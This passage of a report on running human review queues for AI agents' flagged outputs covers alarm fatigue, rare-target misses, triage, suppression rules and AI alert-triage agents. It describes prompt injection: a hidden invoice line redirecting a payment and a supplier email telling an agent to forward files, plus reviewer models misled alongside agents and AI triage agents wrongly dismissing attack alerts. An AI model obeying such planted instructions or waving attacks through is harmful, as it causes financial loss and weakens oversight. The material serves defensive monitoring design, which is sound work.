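The decision table sends a small share of malformed outputs to a person. The cost calculations assumed that this person recognises 90% or even all of the harmful cases, however many harmless ones come in between. At the example company, only about one in 250 of the cases that reach a person is harmful, even after automated review clears most of the harmless ones.

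People who get many alarms that need no action tend to respond less often, more slowly or less carefully. Researchers call this alarm fatigue, and the term covers at least three mechanisms. Reviewers may learn how often the alarm is right and match their response to that rate. They may get more alarms than they can properly consider. They may also miss harmful cases because such cases are rare, even when they have enough time for each alarm.

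### Security alarms that were 50% or 86% false

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a test with 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. They played junior security analysts deciding whether to escalate alarms about "impossible travel", meaning logins to one account from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time available. A login from Seattle and another from Moscow 1.75 hours later could mean that someone has stolen a password, or that the user has a virtual private network, which can make a computer appear to be elsewhere. The volunteers had a guide to judging such cases, but nobody told them how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

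One group judged 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, and the other judged 7 real and 43 false. (The paper calls the resulting 50% and 86% "false alarm rates", but they are shares of the alarms, not of all harmless events.)

| Result | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real alarms that people escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
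| Decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Time for each alarm (mean) | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The base rate alone can explain the drop in precision from 80% to 33%. On average, people in the 50% group escalated 78% of the real alarms and, judging from their overall accuracy, about 28% of the false ones. At the same rates, with 7 real alarms and 43 false ones, they would have escalated about 5.5 real alarms and 12 false ones, a precision of 31%. The result therefore doesn't show that false alarms made anyone's judgment worse.

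The slowdown is better evidence of a change in behaviour. People who saw more false alarms took about 40% longer to get through the same number of cases, perhaps because they checked each alarm more carefully or because they saw too few real ones to learn to recognise them. If the example company's reviewers slowed by the same proportion, someone who could handle 20 cases an hour would handle about 14, and a queue receiving 18 an hour would keep growing.

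The experiment found no significant difference in people's detection rates. But each person in the 86% group saw only seven real alarms, and the group caught 69% on average, compared with 78%, so a moderate decline is still possible. The task also took less than an hour, too short to show the effect of months in the job. The paper cites an earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock that did find worse detection, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless. The example company's queue, at 99.6%, is closer to that.

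### Matching the response to the alarm's reliability

In laboratory experiments that the 2023 paper reviews, people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to about that share of its alarms. This is a poor strategy if they can't tell which alarms are real. Someone who responds to a random 75% of alarms that are right 75% of the time is correct 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) and misses a quarter of the real ones. Someone who responds to every alarm is correct 75% of the time and misses none of the real ones.

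When people know that a system is unreliable and can check its alarms, they investigate them more often, which takes longer but doesn't necessarily make them miss more real problems. When they can't check, they tend to respond to every alarm or to none.

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at work in the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care, and 1.0% of those on a general ward, needed any action. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room.

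| Alarms needing no action from the same patient in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, general ward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The median response times observed on the ward did not rise steadily from the quietest category to the busiest. They were 9.8 minutes in the quietest, 11.6 in the middle one and 8.3 in the busiest. However, the slowest quarter of responses took more than 18 minutes in the quietest category and more than 57 in the busiest. Even in the busiest periods, nurses answered many alarms promptly but left some for almost an hour.

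This is consistent with nurses learning that a particular patient's alarms seldom matter. But they may also have been busier when there were more alarms, and the study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were.

A later study at the same hospital suggests that nurses still recognise urgent alarms. According to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), they responded to 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average, while the median for all 11,745 alarms was 10.4 minutes. A slow average response can therefore reflect sensible priorities, if people can tell which alarms are urgent.

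Air traffic control offers the clearest evidence against a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to true alarms after too many false ones. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more of the true ones or answered them later. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, adds that more false alerts were not associated with more cases of aircraft getting too close.

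The controllers were watching the traffic themselves, and had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A person reviewing a rejected payment, however, usually learns of the case only because the program flagged it.

False alerts can also be far more common than in that study. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African system were false. The finding that controllers coped with a 45% false alert rate may not apply when the rate is 99%.

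### Too many alarms at once

Overload and learned distrust can look the same, since both lead people to dismiss alarms. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate overload from a gradual loss of sensitivity to a familiar alert. They used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City. These clinicians had received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening.

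Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for each five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of all reminders were such repeats. The number of visits a clinician handled made no clear difference, so the problem seems to have been the number of reminders clinicians had to consider at once rather than their total workload.

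A 30% drop in the acceptance rate is large enough that adding a reminder can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose clinicians get three reminders a visit and accept 20% of them, which is close to the typical figures in the study. Over 100 visits, they accept 60. If a fourth reminder lowers the acceptance rate to 14%, they accept only 56, despite seeing 100 more reminders. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the drop. Records alone can't prove that, because clinicians who get more reminders may also have more complicated patients.

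Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from when they were introduced and found no sign that people simply get used to an alert. Acceptance did not decline steadily after an early peak. If the same is true of AI review, changing the colour or wording of a warning will do less good than removing repeats. For example, if 40 payments fail because their memos exceed the same length limit, the program could show the reviewer one entry for all 40.

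Staff who report little fatigue may have stopped using the alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one interviewee said nobody relied on the alerts in the hospital's records system because they were so ineffective, and so there was "no fatigue involved there". A company that surveys its reviewers about fatigue should also check what they do with the cases.

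### Missing what is rarely present

People can miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are not overloaded. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a target that was sometimes absent. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did, according to a summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

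Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect among experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, too little for the radiologists to notice. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, knowing it was an experiment, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital's normal screening had missed.

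The two settings differed in prevalence, and one was real work while the other was a test. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because people should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake.

Much rarer targets may be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

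Missing real cases at these rates would raise the cost of finding each one. The two-stage arrangement at the example company finds a real case every 12.5 days for about $5,600, assuming that people recognise every real case the automated reviewer flags. If they missed 30% of those cases, they would find one every 18 days, at about $8,000 each. If they recognised only 27%, they would find one every 46 days, at about $21,000 each.

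There are two ways in which rarity could cause these misses. People might become worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, or they might demand stronger evidence before calling something harmful. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such decisions, measures the two separately. If H is the share of harmful cases a person flags, F is the share of harmless cases they flag, and z converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve, then

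sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A reviewer with a higher criterion needs more evidence before flagging a case. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists flagged 88% of cancers and 27% of healthy cases in the test session, but 70% and 20% in ordinary work. Their criterion therefore rose from −0.28 to 0.16, while their sensitivity fell from 1.8 to 1.4. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across the research as a whole, the main change is in the criterion.

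Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which people became stricter about reporting rare targets only if they learned after each decision whether it was right. Nearly all of that feedback confirmed that no target was present. A company that tells its reviewers the outcome of every case could have the same effect, because almost every payment will turn out to be fine.

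Some researchers doubt that rarity itself is the problem. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) describes an experiment in which people searched images for a tool without getting any feedback. In one part of the task, only 2% of images had a tool, and people missed 31% of them. A second group, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed only 10%. Many of the misses were apparently slips by people who had seen the tool but had already begun to answer "no".

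People in that experiment answered in under three seconds on average, and Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists usually take 30 to 90 seconds over a scan. They also cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. A reviewer who spends three minutes on a case is less likely to press the wrong key by accident, so a correction key would probably help less. An option to reopen a case they have just closed would still be very easy to add.

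### What better precision, fewer alarms and test cases would fix

Removing false alarms usually improves precision and shortens the queue, but a queue can also get shorter without any gain in precision. If the example company discarded half its queue at random, reviewers would have half as much to read, but real cases would still make up one in 250.

| Mechanism | Better precision | Fewer alarms, at the same precision | Planted test cases |
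| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching the response to reliability | Helps, once reviewers notice | Little effect | May help, if reviewers treat them like real alarms |
| Overload | Helps if each case becomes easier to judge | Helps | Makes it slightly worse |
| Missing rare cases | Helps, because real cases become less rare in the queue | Little effect | Helps with cases like those planted |

Airports already use planted cases. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-rays of real bags. Screeners then see threats more often, and the software gives them feedback and measures their performance.

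Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether adding cases with known targets helps people find other targets. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always had a T and then revealed it, the students found more of the other Ts without raising more false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common, rather than from the feedback alone.

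In another of their experiments, the students looked for both Ts and Os. The extra displays helped them find each letter in proportion to how often it appeared there, so practice with one letter did little to help them find the other. Similarly, a company that plants only test cases of payments to the wrong account may do little to help its reviewers notice an agent emailing out a supplier list. Its test cases should cover each kind of harm it wants reviewers to find.

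Test cases are affordable only if the queue is short. Adding two a day to the example company's queue of 20 would take six minutes and cost $5 a day, and it would raise the share of harmful or apparently harmful cases from 0.4% to more than 9%. If the queue held all 20,000 malformed outputs, reaching 9% would take about 2,000 test cases a day and cost $5,000 a day.

### Alarms that are correct but useless

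Analysts may also object to an alarm that is technically correct. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. The interviews showed that most of these "false positives" were benign triggers, such as an alarm about an outdated version of Java that the organisation had a legitimate reason to keep.

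A more accurate detector wouldn't remove such alarms. The organisation has to change the rule or record an exception. For `888_7th_avenue`, the remedy is a naming rule for street addresses.

This distinction may help explain a disagreement in the research. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem, contrary to what academics usually assume. Analysts who don't count benign triggers as false will report fewer false alarms, even if they spend just as long dismissing them.

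Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees also complained that alarms came without an explanation or enough context about the network and the business. In the survey, 15 of the 20 agreed that keeping up with changes to the network was difficult but necessary for interpreting an alert. A reviewer who sees only "invalid payee" has to find the invoice, the supplier's record and earlier payments. If the program displays these next to the rejected call, the reviewer may judge the same alarm much faster, although its precision hasn't changed.

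People may fail to act on an alarm even when it is correct and has been escalated. During the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target, a newly installed detection tool flagged the malware. The company's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues, who recount the case, suggest that the staff there may have been sceptical of the tool's alarms.

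### Right decisions, wrong reasons

A reviewer can also make the right decision without knowing why it is right. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security centre six cases from the centre's records. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real threat and explain their answer.

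The 12 analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60. In one case, ordinary activity by software developers set off the alarm. Eleven of the 12 correctly dismissed it, but only one could explain the cause. Experience and confidence did not reliably predict good explanations. Many analysts blamed missing information, although nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the centre's database of equipment.

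The analysts gave their best explanations for a scheduled security scan, where the database identified the computer responsible. All 12 judged that case correctly and eight explained it. This supports the interviewees' complaint about context, but also suggests that having the information in the system isn't enough if people can't find it in five minutes.

Time pressure or strict marking may explain some of the low score, and an analyst can understand something without writing it down well. Two of the six cases were real threats, a far higher share than in ordinary work, so we can't tell from the 83% how well the same people would do with a real queue. On the two real threats, they gave the right answer 19 times out of 24.

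Reviewers' intuition is unreliable when a harmful case looks ordinary. A reviewer might approve `888_7th_avenue` because it looks like a street address, which is the right decision for the building managers' invoice. But the reviewer would approve the payment for the same reason if a hidden instruction had supplied the address. Reviewers should have to identify, on the form, the evidence that the account belongs to the supplier.

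### From analysts and nurses to people reviewing AI outputs

None of these studies had people review the outputs of AI agents, so how far each result applies to that task depends on the mechanism that produced it.

The base-rate effect applies fully here because it is arithmetic. The low-prevalence effect probably applies in some form, since it appears in tasks as different as finding letters and reading mammograms, and in both experts and students. Its size here is much less certain. Caruso and colleagues' analysis covers experiments in which 1% to 30% of cases contained a target, whereas the example company's reviewers would see one real case in 250, or one in 200,000 without automated review. They would also be reading text and comparing records instead of searching a picture.

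The effect on response times depends more on the setting. Nurses and air traffic controllers can discover an emergency without the alarm, and the controllers seem to have done so. Someone reviewing held payments is more like the volunteers in the security experiment, who had only the alarm and a guide.

Some AI cases also differ from radiology because someone is trying to deceive the reviewer. A thief, for example, can make a false invoice resemble a supplier's usual one. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of real cases than the medical studies suggest, even if rarity affects them no more than it affects radiologists.

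The company can replace these borrowed figures with its own by counting how many planted cases its reviewers catch. Planting two a day would give it 50 cases in 25 days. If reviewers caught 35, their estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 82%. That would be enough to reject the 90% assumed for held payments, at least for harmful cases that resemble the planted ones.

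## Running the review queue

At the example company, about 20 malformed outputs a day reach a person after automated review. Reading them in the order they arrive would take an hour at three minutes each, and the reviewer might spend most of that hour repeatedly dismissing the same harmless error.

### From an escalated output to a verdict

The company can handle the day's cases in six steps, and a program can do the first four.

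1. Group outputs that failed for the same reason in the same kind of task.
2. Attach the raw output, the list of errors, the task, and what the agent did before and after.
3. Rank the groups by the expected loss that a review can still prevent.
4. Give each group a time limit, and an action that follows automatically if nobody has decided by then.
5. Decide whether the step may go ahead, and whether to undo anything.
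6. Record a verdict.

Grouping can save a lot of work. A survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describes DeepCASE, a system that clusters security alerts by the events that led up to them so that analysts can judge whole clusters. In DeepCASE's evaluation, this cut analysts' workload by 90.53%, and the system underestimated the risk in under 0.001% of cases.

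The case file should include the actions surrounding the malformed output from the start, because they may be hard to find later. At the research centre that Yang and colleagues studied, some scanning alerts lacked the target's address, and the centre periodically deleted its largest logs to save space. Investigating a successful attack there took 53 days on average.

The four verdicts closely follow Yang and colleagues' categories.

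| Verdict | Meaning | What the company does next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | The step did damage, or would have if it had gone ahead | Looks for related steps, and adds a rule and a test case for this kind of harm |
| Attempted but ineffective | Someone tried to cause harm, but the step could not have done any | Blocks the source, and checks whether a better attempt would work |
| Benign trigger | The output broke the rule for a harmless reason | Changes the prompt or the schema |
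| Checker error | The output was valid, and the check rejected it by mistake | Fixes the check and reruns the step |

Yang and colleagues count an attack as real only if it succeeded. A company that holds steps for review should also count the attacks it stopped. Otherwise, the better its reviewers are, the rarer harm will appear, and the company may conclude that it no longer needs them.

Some cases will not fit any verdict. Yang and colleagues couldn't explain 24% of the centre's alerts, even with help from two of its analysts. If the available evidence doesn't settle a case, the reviewer should leave it open and pass it to someone with more access or experience. Recording it as a benign trigger would lead the company to treat something as safe when nobody knows whether it is.

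The verdicts are most useful when they change the rules that produced the cases. For the street-address payees, the company could add the naming rule or, if the bank's software can handle a leading digit, change the schema to accept one. After Yang and colleagues analysed the database break-in, the research centre's staff added a rule to block a type of login attempt that had appeared in the attack. If many cases turn out to be ineffective attempts, the company can split the rule to log the attempts that could not have worked and escalate the rest. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules cause analysts significantly more work if they don't make this distinction or if they don't limit repeated alerts.

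Reviewers also need to write down the harmless explanations they find. At the research centre, 384 internal computers set off alerts for scanning the network. Some were scanners that other departments had set up without telling the security team, and others belonged to security team members who had not documented them.

### One shift of 20 outputs

A harmful case turns up only every 12.5 days at the example company, so most shifts contain none. The invented shift below contains one. The groups are in order of expected loss.

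| Group | Outputs | What the reviewer sees | Time limit | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $9,000 payment to a payee that starts with a digit | 1 | The invoice, both attempts, and the accounts the company has paid before | 1 hour | Harmful |
| Deletion of old invoice files, with a badly formed path | 1 | The files that would go, and whether a backup exists | 1 day | Benign trigger |
| Over-long note copied from a supplier's email | 1 | The email, the note, and the tools the agent could use | 4 hours | Attempted but ineffective |
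| Amount that changed on the retry | 3 | The scanned invoices beside both amounts | 1 day | Benign trigger |
| Rejected currency code | 5 | The code, and the schema versions that the model and the checker used | 1 day | Checker error |
| Internal cost report with a building identifier that starts with a digit | 9 | One example, and a list of any differences among the nine | 2 days | Benign trigger |

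Grouping reduces 20 decisions to six, so the reviewer can spend 25 minutes on the payment and seven on each of the other five groups and finish within the hour.

The payment comes first because the payee is not the company named on the invoice. By the earlier calculation, that mismatch gives a 1 in 134 chance of harm and an expected loss of $67. The reviewer finds that the company has never paid this account and that the payee came from a hidden line in the invoice. The reviewer cancels the payment, then looks up every other step where an agent read something from the same sender.

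The note came from an email that told the model to forward the company's files. The model copied the instruction into a notes field instead of following it, and the agent had no tool for sending files anyway. The verdict is therefore "attempted but ineffective", although the sender may try again with an agent that has one.

The payment and the nine cost reports failed the same rule. If the program had grouped them by error message alone, the reviewer might have read one cost report, seen no harm in it, and approved all ten outputs, including the payment. The program should therefore also compare the tool, the source of the text and the destination. The reviewer should apply one decision to several outputs only if they match in every respect that could affect the harm.

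A naming rule for buildings would prevent the nine bad identifiers, and updating the checker's copy of the schema would prevent the five rejected currency codes. If both errors would otherwise recur daily, these fixes would remove 14 of the 20 outputs and two of the six decisions.

### Fitting the intake to the reviewers

The cost threshold for escalation doesn't account for how many reviewers the company has, so it can easily produce more cases than they can read. It is safer to estimate how many cases they can examine well, then set the threshold to produce that many. Suppose the company's malformed outputs rank as follows.

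| Expected loss that a perfect review would prevent | Cases a day at or above this level | Review time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | 5 | 15 minutes |
| $25 | 20 | 1 hour |
| $10 | 35 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| $2.50 | 60 | 3 hours |

With one hour of reviewing a day, the cut-off is $25. The company could try to lower it by asking reviewers to work twice as fast, and could use planted test cases to check whether that works. Suppose the top 20 cases carry $1,200 of preventable loss a day and the next 20 carry $270. If reviewers spend three minutes on each case and catch 85% of the harmful ones, they read 20 cases and prevent $1,020 of loss. If they spend 90 seconds on each and catch 60%, they read 40 cases but prevent only $882.

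Ndichu and colleagues recommend judging a ranking by its top k alerts, where k is the number that analysts can handle in a day. A reviewer who stops after 20 alerts will miss a harmful case ranked 21st.

The table also shows that the company leaves unread another 40 cases a day that are worth a $2.50 review but fall below the $25 cut-off. If each carries $9 of preventable loss, the total is $360 a day, and reviewing them would take two more hours a day and cost $100. The reviews would save more than they cost even if reviewers caught only 85% of the harmful cases.

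US Bank also limited its alerts to suit its staffing, and the authorities penalised it heavily. Banks must look for signs of money laundering and report them. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018), from 2004 US Bank's monitoring system produced a fixed number of alerts a month instead of applying a risk-based threshold. In a statement agreed with the US Department of Justice, the bank's parent company accepted that the bank had set caps according to "staffing levels and resources". In a separate complaint, the Department alleged that the bank had only 32 investigators when its assets exceeded $340 billion.

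The bank had tested transactions just below the cut-off and knew that the caps were causing it to miss many suspicious ones. FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's agency for financial crime, found that the bank had wilfully broken the law and fined it $185 million. FinCEN adds that another regulator had warned the bank several times about basing caps on the size of its staff.

Any company that caps its queue can make the same mistake, even if it doesn't have a bank's legal duties. It can sensibly use capacity to decide how many cases people read today. But if tests below the cut-off keep finding cases worth reading, the company needs more reviewers, better grouping or a more selective first stage.

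### Overflow and missed time limits

If the program closes the 40 unread cases each night and marks them "benign", the company accepts an expected loss of $360 a day without anyone deciding to. It also corrupts its own records, because an engineer who later uses those verdicts to tune the rules will treat the unread cases as if someone had found them harmless.

The program should label these cases "closed without review" and record the cut-off that applied and the manager who approved it. Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts that nobody made a decision on. That rate would be 67% for the 60 cases worth reviewing. A manager who sees the figure every week can accept the risk, pay for more reviewing, or send the overflow to a stronger automated reviewer.

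Only audit cases can be closed without review. If the program is holding a payment, someone has to release or cancel it, and releasing it automatically at the end of the day would defeat the purpose of holding it.

Time limits need a similar default. According to *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, the outsourcing company Capita received a high-priority alert within ten minutes of a break-in but took 58 hours to respond, against a target of one hour. Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO Issues a £14 Million Fine for Poor Data Security* adds that Capita often had one analyst per shift. The regulator thought that isolating the infected device within four hours would probably have prevented the data theft and ransomware that followed.

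Capita's one-hour target evidently did not trigger any action when the hour ran out. At the example company, when a held payment passes its time limit, the program should keep it on hold, alert a second person and tell the supplier about the delay. If the case is an audit, the program should suspend the agent's access to payments until someone reviews the case. An automatic response like this disrupts some harmless work, so the company should reserve it for the groups with the largest expected losses.

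### AI systems that triage security alerts

The example company's automated reviewer costs two cents a case, catches 80% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Recent tests of AI systems on security alerts suggest this combination may be hard to achieve.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several AI agents. One agent decides which kinds of investigation an alert needs, such as a check for logins from places too far apart. Others follow a set procedure for each kind and query the company's records. A final agent combines their findings and escalates the alert if any investigation warrants it. Otherwise, it assigns the alert to one of four categories: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed rule, bad data, or too little evidence. Separating flawed rules from bad data would also help with checker errors, because the two need different fixes.

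| System | F1 score on alerts needing action | Time per alert | Tokens per alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with tools | 0.66 | 45 seconds | 4,152 |
| CORTEX | 0.78 | 152 seconds | 23,600 |

The F1 score combines precision with the share of real cases found, and 1 is perfect. It doesn't show how many attacks a system missed. CORTEX also lowered the false positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%. Wei and colleagues calculate that rate unusually, from the alerts that a system judged to need no action, so it isn't comparable with the 0.1% above.

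Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured missed attacks directly. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a company network, including a staged attack, and gave AI agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. The agents could search the surrounding records before deciding whether to dismiss or escalate an alert. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the work, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the five setups missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

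The search records show that agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One approach dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search found something. Asking an agent to check its own answer made its decisions less accurate. One form of self-review corrected 16 decisions but spoiled 79, and another corrected 25 but spoiled 132. The agents also searched no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although nobody would look again at a dismissed alert.

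Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA to address these problems. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a proposed decision. A second challenges the proposal without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A third judges the case and can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search was reasonably complete. Everything goes into a record that the agents can add to but not overwrite. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people.

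The debate between agents probably explains less of this improvement than the design suggests. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first agent alone scored 0.917 and the full system scored 0.952, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the main test, the judge overruled the first agent 31 times, each time to dismiss a harmless alert. The review therefore removed false alarms but caught no attacks that the first agent had missed. Much of the benefit seems to come from how the first agent gathers and records evidence, which is also the easiest part to copy.

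AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%, and cost about 11 cents an alert. If it performed equally well on the example company's 20,000 malformed outputs, it would cost $2,180 a day and send people about 235 harmless cases, which would take nearly 12 hours to read. Finding each real case would cost about $28,600, compared with $5,600 for the invented reviewer.

Such a system would work better as a second stage. With the two-cent reviewer on its sensitive setting, which catches 90% of harmful cases and flags 200 outputs a day, AIDA would cost $22 a day to run. People would see two or three cases a day and find a harmful one every 11.5 days. These figures assume that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If one model wrongly flags a harmless case, the other may well flag it too, so the real queue would probably be longer.

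Most of the evidence in this field comes from tests like these. Of the 87 main studies in Ndichu and colleagues' survey, only nine used real alerts from a working security centre or a deployed system, and only one tested its method in more than one environment. The survey treats published results as upper bounds. It also describes a ten-month study of 45 analysts who had access to GPT-4. They used it mainly to understand commands and to write or edit text, and made the important decisions themselves. A company that doesn't yet trust an AI system to close cases could start by having it assemble the case file.

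### When the reviewer resembles the agent

A reviewing model may share the weaknesses of the model whose output it reviews, especially if both come from the same developer. An invoice that misleads the payments agent may also mislead the reviewer.

Tsegai and colleagues' results give some idea of how much mistakes can overlap. All five of the original approaches missed the same 26 attack alerts. If each had missed alerts independently at its own rate, all five would have missed only about nine. But AIDA caught 23 of the 26 using the same model, so many of those misses came from how the agents searched rather than from the model being unable to recognise something.

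Giving the reviewer different evidence may therefore help as much as using a different model. In a second test, AIDA missed an attack because its first agent searched too narrowly, and the other two agreed with the first after seeing the same incomplete record. At the example company, the reviewer should get the supplier's account details from the company's own records, not from the invoice. An ordinary program can also compare the details in the records with those on the invoice, and the invoice's wording can't change how it makes the comparison.

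Overlapping mistakes could make the reviewer much less useful than its test results suggest. Suppose half of the harmful cases come from text that misleads both models, and the reviewer catches 30% of those and 80% of the others. It would then catch 55% overall, and people would find a real case every 18 days instead of every 12.5. Since these studies used network alerts, they don't show how large the effect is for a model that reviews the output of a similar one. The company can measure it by planting cases that have already misled its agent.

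### Suppression rules

After dismissing the same harmless error many times, a reviewer will want to stop seeing it. A suppression rule, also called an exclusion, stops the program from raising an alarm under certain conditions. Such a rule would suit the nine cost reports if the company can't change the prompt immediately.

Each such rule may be reasonable when someone writes it, but people rarely remove one later. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks on computers. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

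One rule in the collection raises an alarm when a program loads a Windows component that both backup software and ransomware use. The rule has gained 27 exclusions, of which 24 are still in force and three were replaced by versions with different spelling. One exclusion covers everything in the "Program Files" folder. Its author left a comment asking users to replace the folder with the specific programs they run, but the exclusion in the public rule has not changed in three and a half years.

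Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because excluded cases never raise the alarms that prompt people to review a rule. The timing fits this explanation, since 76% of removals happened within a year and almost none after two. Exclusions also lasted about as long on rules that were the only defence against a technique as on rules with backups. However, that comparison included only 71 exclusions on rules without backups, so it could have missed a modest difference.

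The study has limits. One of the researchers checked a sample of the detected exclusions by hand and confirmed 83% of those that could be judged. The collection is public and serves many organisations, so a company's private rules may behave differently. An old exclusion may also still be valid if the program it covers is still harmless.

Even so, many rules could accumulate. If the example company added two suppression rules a week and they lasted as long as SigmaHQ's, it would have about 280 in force after three years. With a 90-day expiry and no renewals, it would have about 26. The rule for the cost reports could look like this.

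| Part of the rule | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | Building identifiers that start with a digit, in internal cost reports only, under the current schema |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for the reporting tool |
| Expiry | 90 days, or the next change of model or schema if that comes first |
| Logging | Save every matching output and count them each week |

An exclusion rule needs an owner because usually nobody is responsible for removing it later, even though someone was responsible for adding it when the noise appeared. When the rule reaches its expiry date, the owner should have to explain why the exclusion is still necessary instead of just clicking to renew it.

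An exclusion should be narrow and depend on facts that an outsider can't control. In SigmaHQ, 64.1% of the exclusions based on file locations applied to any program with the right file name, which an attacker can choose. A payment exclusion based on the company name printed on an invoice would have the same flaw, whereas the account number in the company's own records would be much harder to fake. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend starting reviews with exclusions that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy. These made up 12.3% of the total, so reviewing them first is manageable.

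Continuing to log suppressed outputs preserves some of the evidence that would otherwise be lost. If the cost-report rule normally matches nine outputs a day and suddenly matches 90, the program should alert its owner, even though each output would have stayed hidden on its own. The owner can also check a few of the saved outputs before renewing the rule. If one of them is a payment, the rule's scope was too wide.

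## Checking the rule with failure rates and random audits

Reviewers at the example company see only the 20 or so malformed outputs a day that the rule escalates. They don't see the other 19,980, or the 980,000 steps that pass the format check, so their verdicts can't reveal mistakes there. The company can check the whole stream by tracking how often outputs fail and having people read a random sample of the outputs that the program resampled, repaired or passed.

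### Failure rates by group

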